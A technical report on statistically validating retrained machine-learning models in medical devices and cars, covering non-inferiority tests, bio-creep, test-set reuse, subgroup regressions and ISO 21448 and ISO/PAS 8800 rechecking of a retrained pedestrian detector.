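Superiority and non-inferiority tests both use a test set to estimate the difference in sensitivity, new version minus old. They also use a lower confidence bound, which lies above the true difference in at most 5% of tests. The new version passes a superiority test if the bound is above zero. It passes a non-inferiority test if the bound is above the negative of the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss in sensitivity allowed. For example, if the margin is 2 points, the estimate is −0.5 points and the bound is −1.8 points, the new version passes the non-inferiority test but fails the superiority test.

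A manufacturer can test one update for both superiority and non-inferiority. If it retrained a pedestrian detector to cope with low sun, it might require superiority on low-sun images and non-inferiority on all others. Requiring superiority everywhere would block most useful updates, because few improve everything.

A common mistake is to release an update because the test found no significant loss. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new version is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the estimate has a standard error of 10. A rule that blocks an update only when the test detects harm releases this version 56% of the time. A non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a smaller and noisier test makes release easier, so a manufacturer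 has an incentive to collect less data.

### Comparing both versions on the same cases

Manufacturers can get much more out of a test set by running both versions on the same cases. Where the versions agree, the difference is zero, so only the disagreements add uncertainty. If the new version is truly as good as the old one, the number of positive cases needed is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p / m²

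Here p is the share of positives on which the versions disagree, and m is the margin. The value z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error, the chance that a version exactly at the margin passes. The value z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, the chance that an equally good version passes. With a 2-point margin and 4% disagreement, n = 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.02², or about 620 positives. For the nodule software, a positive is a patient who has a nodule, so if 5% of X-rays show one, the manufacturer needs about 12,400 X-rays.

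The table shows how the number changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Positives needed |
|---|---|
| None | 620 |
| The versions disagree on 8% of positives | 1,240 |
| The margin is 1 point | 2,470 |
| The new version is truly 1 point better | 270 |
| The new version is truly 1 point better and must pass a superiority test | 2,470 |
| Each version runs on different patients, with a sensitivity of 90% | 2,780 for each version |

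These figures assume independent cases. Thirty frames of one pedestrian crossing the road are closer to one case than to thirty, so a carmaker should count encounters rather than frames. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about test examples that share a document, a writer or an annotation batch.

The formula does not determine what margin the manufacturer should choose. A 2-point margin on sensitivity means accepting up to 20 more missed nodules per 1,000 patients who have one, and somebody has to judge whether the benefits of the update justify that. The manufacturer should fix the margin before it sees any results. It has an incentive to choose a wide one, because a 10-point margin reduces the formula's result to 25 positives, which is too few for its approximation to work.

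### Bio-creep

A margin that is acceptable for one update may allow too much loss over a series. Suppose the baseline version of a detector finds 90% of pedestrians, and each update must come within 10 points of the version it replaces. Three updates that each lose 10 points would all pass, but together they would lower sensitivity to 60%. If every update must instead come within 10 points of the baseline version, the total permitted loss stays at 10 points however many updates follow.

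This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be non-inferior to the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because manufacturers can change it quickly and easily. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. Requiring an improvement doesn't prevent bio-creep, because successive updates can trade one measure against another. If one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

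Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies with a 5-point margin. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing trades like these. In another, its proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Policy | When it approves an update | Repeated trades | Improvement, then swings |
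|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Always | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% |

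In the first simulation, Reset produced bio-creep. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by roughly 7 points. Baseline prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer lose earlier gains, because an update much worse than the latest version could still beat the first. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to test each update against both the first and latest versions, as the FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a cumulative budget that shrinks with each tolerated loss.

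BAC (bad approval count) is a policy that keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time below a set limit. A bad approval is an update that is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Each test uses part of an error budget, which is restored when the test leaves the window. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. Only a version shown to be superior to the previous benchmark counts as an improvement, so a manufacturer cannot gain extra budget by switching back and forth between two similar models.

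These protections slow good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic policies cannot control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

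*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees also assume that patients and data sources stay the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC ended with 63% sensitivity, while the original model would have reached 77%. Updates that were worse on average had looked better at particular moments. Roads and hospitals change too, so the manufacturer should run the baseline version on current data alongside each update, because scores from old data cannot show how the two versions compare now.

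### Many candidates and one test set

A single candidate exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer tests 20 such candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using fresh data for each test does not help, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5%, the manufacturer can test each candidate at the 0.25% level, or use development data to choose one candidate and test only that one. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search over 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Without a correction, the search released one of them in 97.5% of trials; with the correction, it did so in 3.0%.

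Reusing one test set can also make an updated model look better than it is. Suppose the manufacturer tests 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the old version, on the 620 positives from the earlier example. Each measured difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the differences vary independently, the best candidate will look about 1.5 points better than the old version on average. This apparent gain is due to chance and will not carry over to new patients if the manufacturer picks that candidate. Developers can also learn from a test set without training the model on it. If they see that the model missed nodules behind the heart, they can work on those cases until the score improves, while similar errors elsewhere remain.

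The most reliable remedy is a new test set for each update, but 620 confirmed nodules every few weeks would be expensive. A cheaper remedy is to sequester the test set, with a separate team or an outside body holding the images, running each candidate and returning only the result. Reporting only pass or fail and capping the number of attempts limit what developers can learn. If they hear only "fail" until a candidate passes, testing each of up to 20 candidates at 0.25% keeps the total risk within 5%, even on the same images. This calculation no longer applies once candidates have passed and the developers have moved on to later updates. A stored test set also becomes outdated, and it may lack a measurement that a later model uses. Feng and colleagues note that methods for protecting reused test data cannot evaluate a modification that adds such a measurement.

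A small company may have no data to spare for a separate test. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a rule for this situation, using only the labels already available:

1. Divide the labeled data into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and judge it on the third, then repeat until each part has served once for judging.
3. Combine the three judgments and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies.
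4. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95% of the resamples.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the common practice of accepting any candidate that scores higher on validation data. A false improvement was an accepted update that did no better than the current model on separate data. On 11 datasets not used in development, the share of false improvements was 19.1% under the common practice and 1.1% under BRIDGE. On 12 medical tasks it fell from 20.0% to zero, although the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis treated the six data sources as the units. Across all five collections, false improvements made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, but at most 4% of those with a gain above 2 points.

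BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. On the 11 new datasets, for every 100 decisions, it accepted 24.9 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while the simple rule accepted 59.5. An ordinary separate test set controlled false improvements about as well, but it left less data for choosing the update and accepted fewer good ones. Much of the benefit came from requiring clear evidence of a minimum gain. When Sunaryono kept that requirement but chose and judged updates on the same data, the rate of false improvements on the new datasets was 2.7%, not significantly different from BRIDGE's.

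The method is hard to apply directly to a pedestrian detector. The study covers models for tabular data, not raw images, and most of its updates were new decision thresholds or mixtures of models, not models retrained on new data. BRIDGE also reselects the final candidate on all the data after the decision, so the released version may differ from the versions it evaluated. A manufacturer of a safety-critical product would still need to test the exact version it intends to release.

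### The Fibresolve update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that IMVARIA made to Fibresolve under its change control plan. Version 1 uses only a CT scan to recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

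The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from PUFAIR, the study that had supported the authorization of version 1. Of these patients, 83 had the disease. Version 2 had to be non-inferior on sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 10 points for each.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
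| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed both tests easily. Neither difference establishes an improvement, because both intervals include zero and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the paired comparisons were not statistically significant. Among the 137 patients with the thin-slice scans Fibresolve is intended for, sensitivity was 57.5% compared with 55.0%, a difference of one patient out of 40.

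The two versions gave different verdicts on only ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 found four cases of the disease that version 1 had missed, but missed one that version 1 had found. It also removed four false alarms and added one. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, but this seems to compare how often each version gave a positive verdict, which was 63 times for both. Comparing correct verdicts instead gives eight changes for the better and two for the worse, with a p-value of about 0.11.

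The margin was generous. A 10-point loss would be about eight of the 34 cases that version 1 found, or nearly a quarter. The team set the margin in advance from the lower confidence bound for version 1, which for sensitivity was 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate. This method permits a larger loss when the original study is less certain, so a smaller study would have justified a looser margin. Fibresolve's result would also have met a 2-point margin, because its lower limit was −1.2. But that limit depends on five changed verdicts among the patients with the disease, and one or two more losses would have moved it noticeably.

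Reusing the cohort meant that both versions were tested on equally difficult patients. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of them, and none of them was in the training data. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 for patients like these. It is weaker evidence that version 2 is better, because IMVARIA published version 1's results on this cohort before the team validated version 2, and knowing those results can influence design even if nobody trains on the cases. The resulting bias is probably small if the team scored only the single planned modification that the paper describes, but it would grow if the company tried several versions on the cohort or used the same 300 patients for version 3.

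The cohort also cannot show how version 2 performs on today's patients, because its data date from 2005 to 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation and that several subgroups were small. Both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8% for patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the predicted value, so the added measurements did not help with the mild cases that are hardest to detect. Another 29 patients had no lung capacity measurement and received version 1's result in both arms, so the two versions could not differ on them. This made non-inferiority slightly easier to show.

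### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in a test set, 5% of whom use wheelchairs. After retraining, it finds 92% of pedestrians without wheelchairs but only 70% of wheelchair users. Overall sensitivity rises to 90.9%, so the update passes a test based on the average. To prevent this, the manufacturer can name groups in advance and require non-inferiority in each.

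Zhang and colleagues developed a release procedure of this kind. The manufacturer fixes the groups, called slices, and a tolerance for each. It then tests one chosen candidate against the current version on data not used to choose the candidate, and keeps the current version if the candidate fails in any group. Each group's test can use the full 5% error rate, with no correction for the number of groups, because the candidate must pass every test. A candidate that is unsafe in one group therefore gets through only if that group's own test wrongly passes it.

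In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 examples each, an update left one group's loss slightly beyond the tolerance. The procedure released this harmful update in 2.6% of trials. A rule that blocked updates only when it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% with a single group. The rule did worse with more groups because it required stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms.

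Testing each group separately takes a lot of data. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. To raise that to 80%, the manufacturer would need about 1,340 positives in every group under the earlier assumptions, or 13,400 in total. Zhang and colleagues' only experiments with real data used networks that learned to read handwritten digits, and the procedure rejected every candidate. With about 36 test examples per digit, the general form of the statistical bound they used has a margin of error of about 41 points, compared with a tolerance of 3 points, so no realistic improvement could have passed.

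A manufacturer that cannot find 1,340 wheelchair users could set a wider margin for that group, but it should state that the test can rule out only large losses. It could also collect extra examples of the groups at greatest risk, or stage scenes on a test track. Pooling wheelchair users with other pedestrians would make the numbers look better but could again hide losses among wheelchair users. Group tests also do not protect people in groups that nobody thought to list.

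Even within a group, the average can stay the same while an updated model makes new mistakes, called regressions. If two equally good versions disagree on 4% of 620 positives, there will be about 12 regressions and 12 corrections. Engineers can look at all 12 regressions, and if eight show children stepping out from behind parked vans, the carmaker has found a serious problem in an update that passed its statistical test. A plan can limit the regression rate, require a person to review each regression, and put the release on hold if the regressions share a dangerous cause. Requiring no regressions would block nearly every retrained model, because retraining changes some of the errors a model makes even when the data stay the same.

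### Labeling only the disagreements

Much of the cost of these tests comes from establishing the right answers, especially if radiologists have to read every scan. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this cost with a method called DISCERN, which runs both versions of the model on the same stream of unlabeled data. If they disagree on at most 0.4% of inputs, their accuracy cannot differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. DISCERN can therefore approve some updates without any labels. For the rest, people label a sample of the disagreements until there is enough evidence to approve the update or raise an alarm. The statistics allow the manufacturer to check the results continuously and stop at any time.

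Balachandran replayed 785 pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labeled every input in order. In the main experiment, DISCERN caught 651 of 660 harmful updates that lost at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 audits of updates that were no worse than the old version.

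The savings depend on several assumptions. The error measure must depend only on the model's final answer, so DISCERN's main method does not cover an update that changes confidence scores but not final answers. The decision to label a case must not depend on its outcome, so the estimate becomes biased if engineers add cases because customers complained about them. The data must remain stable. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of change, the confidence intervals missed their target in 15.9% of runs, above the 5% limit, though regularly restarting the calculation reduced this to 6.5%.

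For emergency braking, the carmaker must choose the measure of accuracy carefully. Suppose pedestrians appear in 0.5% of images. A new version that missed every one of them and otherwise agreed with the old version would disagree on at most 0.5% of images, so with a 1-point tolerance DISCERN could approve it without any labels. To limit the loss of sensitivity to 2 points, the carmaker would have to set the tolerance at 0.01% of all images, and at that level it would almost always need labels. The people doing the labeling also never see cases where both versions are wrong. DISCERN can show that an update is no worse than its predecessor, but the carmaker needs a separate test to show that either version is good enough.

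A manufacturer can spread one error budget over any number of updates by giving each audit a smaller share than the last. With a total of 5%, for example, the first audit might get 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Balachandran presents this as control of bio-creep, but the budget limits only wrong verdicts. Ten updates could each receive a correct verdict and still lose almost 1 point, for a total loss of almost 10 points, so the manufacturer still has to compare each update with the baseline version.

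### Variation between training runs

Each of these tests evaluates a single trained model. Because runs of the same training process can differ so much, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a run fails. The average score is a poor substitute, since a process with a higher average can also fail more often. They propose a "recipe card" that states the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number that missed the required score, and an upper bound on the failure rate.

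A developer needs 59 training runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a training procedure fails less than 5% of the time. A carmaker that retrains a large network every few weeks is unlikely to train it 59 times for each update. The results would not automatically carry over to the next update either, because Choi and colleagues treat the same procedure with new data as a new recipe. In their experiments, a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

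The manufacturer can test the particular model it intends to ship, but the reliability of a pass still depends on how often training runs produce unacceptable models. Suppose the test passes 5% of unacceptable models and 80% of good ones. If one run in five produces an unacceptable model, about 1.5% of the models that pass will be unacceptable. If nine in ten do, the share rises to 36% with the same test. An assessor who sees only the passing result cannot tell these situations apart, so the manufacturer should record every run and every failed test along with the version it releases.

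## Rechecking a retrained perception layer under the automotive SOTIF standard

The statistical tests in the previous section require an existing list of test cases. A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian detector has to decide which driving situations belong on that list and which of them to test again. Its main guide is ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) published as a full standard three years after a provisional version.

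### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in electronics and software, assumes that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. It covers faults such as a corrupted update file that stops the detector from working. But if the file arrives intact, the network can compute exactly what its parameters specify and still fail to recognize a man walking in front of a low sun. The car then does not brake, even though nothing has broken.

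ISO 21448 covers hazards like this one, which arise from functional insufficiencies. Some are insufficiencies of specification, where engineers asked for the wrong thing or left something out, as in the contract discussed earlier that omits people on electric scooters. Others are performance insufficiencies, limits on what the system can do, such as poor detection in glare. Retraining can reduce a performance insufficiency, but it will not close a gap in the specification unless somebody notices it. ISO acknowledges that engineers could classify all of these insufficiencies as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already includes, but holds that they need different countermeasures.

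An insufficiency does harm only when a specific condition of a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. In the running example, low sun behind a pedestrian activates the network's weakness in glare. The network fails to detect the pedestrian, and the car drives on unless the driver brakes.

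### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The table uses the numbering in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The examples are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in clear daylight, and the car brakes | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun, and the car often brakes too late |
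| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has thought of a pedestrian carrying a surfboard, but the car brakes | Area 3: nobody has thought of a pedestrian in a mascot costume, and the car does not brake |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. When engineers discover a scenario in area 3, it moves to area 2, where they can work on it.

This sorting holds for only one version of the detector. After a retrain, engineers still know the scenarios in areas 1 and 2, but they have to retest each one to find out which area it now belongs to. Unknown scenarios are more troublesome because they can move from area 4 to area 3 without anyone noticing. This would happen if the old detector recognized the person with the surfboard by luck and the new one does not.

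### What a retraining reopens at each step

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the nine clauses of the standard that set out the work. The clauses follow the development of a function from its first specification, so a manufacturer has to work out which parts to revisit after retraining. The last column gives a suggested answer for a detector whose camera, core and operational design domain (ODD) have not changed.

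| Clause | Step | What a retraining reopens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the function | The record of the detector's known weaknesses |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | Little, unless the car now brakes at different times or drivers come to rely on it more |
| 7 | Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The whole list, because some entries may no longer apply and others may be missing |
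| 8 | Modify the function if the risk is too high | Any safeguard that engineers designed around an old weakness |
| 9 | Choose test methods and validation targets | The choice of scenarios, but not the targets |
| 10 | Test known scenarios | Results for the detector and for the complete car |
| 11 | Estimate the risk from unknown scenarios | The estimate, because it came from driving with the old detector |
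| 12 | Decide on release | The decision, every time |
| 13 | Monitor the function in use | The comparison between field data and the risk estimate made at release |

A validation target, such as completing an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behavior, is a value that the manufacturer uses to argue that it has met an acceptance criterion. In the standard's example for emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. Retraining does not change this limit, but it makes the existing driving record weaker evidence that the car is within it, and replacing that record can take a very large number of miles.

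Retraining a perception network to the same specification does not exempt it from rechecking, because SOTIF also covers performance insufficiencies in how engineers implemented the specification. The wording of clause 8 could mislead a manufacturer on this point, because ISO defines a functional modification as an alteration of the functional specification, and this retraining doesn't alter it.

Clause 10 treats tests of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system separately, which helps determine which old test results remain valid after retraining. If the braking core is unchanged and the new detector gives it the same kind of output, the planning and actuation results can remain valid, but the manufacturer has to repeat at least some of the integrated tests.

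Clause 13, on the operation phase, was added after the 2019 provisional version and requires a process for monitoring the function in use and resolving the problems this reveals. If the detector is updated every few weeks, the manufacturer needs to record which version was running at each incident. Otherwise it will mix failures from several versions of the detector and be unable to check the risk estimate for any of them.

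### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to complex sensing systems whether or not they use machine learning. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for the AI parts of a car, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and leaves hazard analysis to them. It starts from the safety requirements that engineers have already assigned to the AI system and explains how to refine them, how to manage data, and what to do after deployment.

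Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the specification for a camera system that recognizes stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis first sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then use the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance to derive requirements for the network, such as detecting a stop sign within 80 meters in 95% of frames and placing it within 1.2 meters of its true position. They translate these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

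Hawkins warns that engineers who use a combined score need to understand how it reflects each of the original requirements. This matters even more after retraining, because the new network could miss more signs but place the rest more accurately, and so keep the same score. The manufacturer should therefore check each original requirement directly.

ISO/PAS 8800 also treats datasets as something to specify, analyze for safety, verify and maintain. Engineers must be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, the car was meant for British roads but about 52,000 images came from German ones, so the team removed irrelevant signs and added synthetic images of heavy rain. One requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of the six features. There are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so the dataset would average about 30 images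 per combination, which is less than one for each of its 43 classes of sign. Most datasets cannot cover every combination, so engineers have to choose the ones that matter most.

Engineers also need to review the data requirements at each retrain. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal, which the network then fails to detect on the road. If engineers add pictures of the animal but do not correct the dataset's specification, the next team to rebuild the dataset may leave the animal out again.

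ISO/PAS 8800 provides for collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument after deployment. One subclause covers "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", which implies that a manufacturer should re-approve a retrained network before redeploying it in cars. ISO standards are voluntary, so the approval can be internal unless a law requires more.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the specification for assuming that somebody has already derived acceptable error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask the driver to take over. Hawkins's example has a similar gap because it omits the permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check whether detection in 95% of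 frames is enough. Without such a figure, a manufacturer can show that a retrained network meets its requirement, but not that meeting the requirement makes the car safe.

### A retraining that helps on average and hurts in low sun

Suppose the carmaker has low sun in its ODD and retrains the detector mainly on images of rain and night driving. It then runs the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians. It had set a limit for each class of scenario before the first release. All the figures are hypothetical.

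| Scenario class | Encounters | Highest miss rate allowed | Missed by old detector | Missed by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 6,000 | 3% | 120 (2.0%) | 60 (1.0%) |
| Rain | 1,500 | 6% | 75 (5.0%) | 45 (3.0%) |
| Night | 1,500 | 10% | 120 (8.0%) | 75 (5.0%) |
| Partly hidden pedestrian | 500 | 12% | 50 (10.0%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| Low sun | 500 | 8% | 30 (6.0%) | 55 (11.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 395 (4.0%) | 280 (2.8%) |

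The new detector misses 29% fewer pedestrians and easily meets the overall limit, but it fails the limit for low sun. This failure is probably not due to chance, because a detector with a true miss rate of 8% in low sun would have 55 or more misses in 500 encounters only about 1% of the time.

Whether the failure should block the update depends partly on how the manufacturer justifies its acceptance criteria. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that ISO 21448 permits. One requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. The new detector could satisfy both, because both allow gains in some conditions to offset losses in others. A third principle requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The update would fail this test if a few more weeks of training could restore performance in low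 sun. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe dividing the overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario, which would reveal the loss in low sun.

The total also overstates the improvement, because low sun dazzles drivers too. Suppose that after a missed detection the driver avoids a collision nine times in ten in other conditions, but only half the time in low sun. The old detector's misses then lead to 36.5 + 15 = 51.5 collisions and the new detector's to 22.5 + 27.5 = 50, so collisions fall by only 3% although misses fall by 29%.

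The carmaker could reject the update and keep the old detector, losing the gains in rain and at night. It could retrain with more low-sun images, but it would then have to test every class again, because the correction might undo some of those gains. Or it could restrict the ODD by switching the system off in low sun and telling the driver.

The restriction would make emergency braking less safe, because a system that is switched off misses all 500 pedestrians in low sun, whereas the new detector misses 55. Restrictions make more sense for functions that create a danger when active, such as hands-off steering, or where the problem is ghost braking. They also depend on the car recognizing the condition it is supposed to avoid. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating a learned component's performance in different situations, points out that it may be uncertain whether a car is in a given situation.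 Leaving the ODD would not end the carmaker's responsibility either, because the hazard analysis in ISO 21448 also covers situations outside the ODD. The best course here is probably to leave the old detector in the cars and retrain.

### Full or selective retesting

Engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining through the code as they can with an ordinary patch. The new training data is also a poor guide to what will change. In the example, the carmaker added images of rain and night, and the perception layer got worse in low sun.

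*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* shares the modular view that an update may need only local rechecking if it preserves the interface contract, but adds that researchers have not yet developed principled rules for deciding when that is enough. In practice, a manufacturer must also test a retrained detector widely to find out whether it still meets its contract.

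The carmaker can therefore run the new detector on every stored encounter and save the more expensive tests of the whole car for selected scenarios. These should include scenarios where the two versions disagree, where a miss would do the most harm, and where the new detector responds noticeably earlier or later. *Suraksha*, a framework for evaluating autonomous vehicles, measures how sensitive a vehicle's safety is to changes in its perception settings across a set of driving situations. This kind of analysis could help engineers find the situations where a small loss of detection would most reduce safety.

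The carmaker should also test a random sample of the scenarios it did not select. If all 300 scenarios in a sample give the same result as before, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected scenarios would now give a different result. A failure in this sample would suggest that the selection method misses scenarios that the update affects. A full retest of the car is safer after a change of camera, a wider ODD or a change in what the confidence score means, because many old results then rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

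### What replay and simulation can show

Replay means running a new detector on sensor recordings from earlier drives. It is fast, uses real images, and gives the old and new versions the same input. But it needs reference data, a reliable record of where the pedestrians actually were. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) treats such data as one of the three main elements of perception testing, along with metrics and scenarios.

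The way a manufacturer collects recordings can bias the results. If cars save footage only when the detector reports a pedestrian, the archive will contain few of the people the old detector missed. Tests on that archive will therefore reveal pedestrians the new version newly misses, but few that it newly detects. Recording at random times, or whenever the driver brakes hard, reduces this problem.

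Replay also stops being realistic once the new detector would have made the car behave differently. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the old detector starts braking for a pedestrian half a second later than the new one would have. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², one second after the new detector started braking, the car would be 3 meters behind its recorded position and moving 4 m/s more slowly. Every later frame shows the road from the wrong place. The pedestrian and the driver behind might also have reacted to the earlier braking.

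Replay can show whether and when the new detector would first trigger emergency braking, including new cases of ghost braking. It cannot show whether the car would then stop in time, though engineers can often calculate that from the speed and distance. This limitation is more serious for a system that steers continuously, because small differences between its path and the recorded one accumulate from the start.

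In a closed-loop simulation, the car's path responds to the detector's output, so engineers can follow an encounter to its end and repeat it at different speeds. They can also stage situations too dangerous for a real road. However, a network may respond differently to computer-generated glare than to real glare, so the low-sun failure might not appear in the simulator. Engineers can avoid artificial images by simulating the detector's errors statistically, but they must then remeasure those errors after every retrain.

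Track tests use real light and real brakes but cover few scenarios. Manufacturers need to combine them with simulation and real driving, and the standard offers limited help in choosing the mix. ASAM, which develops standards for automotive testing, complained in *ISO 21448 SOTIF* that a draft of the standard did not explain how to combine the three methods. The final version still leaves manufacturers to justify their own mix. A reasonable check is to repeat some track tests in the simulator with each new detector. If the results differ, the manufacturer should not rely on the simulator for similar scenarios.

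### The Apollo case study and later applications

Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, applied this kind of analysis to Apollo, an open-source driving system led by the Chinese company Baidu. Their supporting data, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), covers version 7.0 on a 3.4-kilometer stretch of the A270 highway in the Netherlands. The team described the operating conditions, identified hazards, and used fault trees to turn system-wide safety goals into goals for individual components. They derived 58 safety requirements from these goals and looked for design decisions in Apollo that would satisfy them. Apollo met 38 of the requirements at the design level but failed most of those specific to machine learning.

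The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it examined an old version of Apollo on a single road. It also assessed the design without measuring how often Apollo made mistakes. Its method is still useful for updates, since it shows which requirements retraining could help meet. For example, if a design has no way of detecting that the camera is dazzled, retraining the pedestrian detector will not add one.

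More recent applications include Hawkins's work on stop signs and the 2026 analysis of hands-off driving by Abbaspour and colleagues. Both are worked examples on paper that show how to derive requirements for a detector, but not how well the process works when a manufacturer repeats it every few weeks.

### When to stop looking

One objection to ISO 21448 is that it never says when a manufacturer has looked hard enough for unknown hazards. Delseny and colleagues quote its aim of reducing unsafe unknown situations "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", which leaves much to judgment. Betschinske and colleagues report that there is no general agreement on how much testing is enough. They also reviewed proposals for reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO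 21448 Compliance*, adds that no mature method exists for systematically finding triggering conditions.

A defender of the standard can reply that it does require a stopping rule, since the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria and validation targets and then meet them. The emergency-braking example ties the criterion to an outside figure, the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. No standard could give one number for every function, and ISO/PAS 8800 similarly says that the range of AI applications is too wide for detailed requirements. The search also continues after release, through monitoring under clause 13.

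These replies are convincing for hazards frequent enough to count but less so for rare ones, and the manufacturer still chooses most of the targets. An assessor could ask for evidence of how complete the list of triggering conditions is. Suppose engineers trace 200 detection failures to their triggering conditions, and 10 of those conditions appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then suggests that about 10 in 200, or 5%, of further failures will come from conditions not yet on the list. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it does not measure how severe the new failures will be. Engineers also have to restart the count after a retrain, because the new detector fails in different places.

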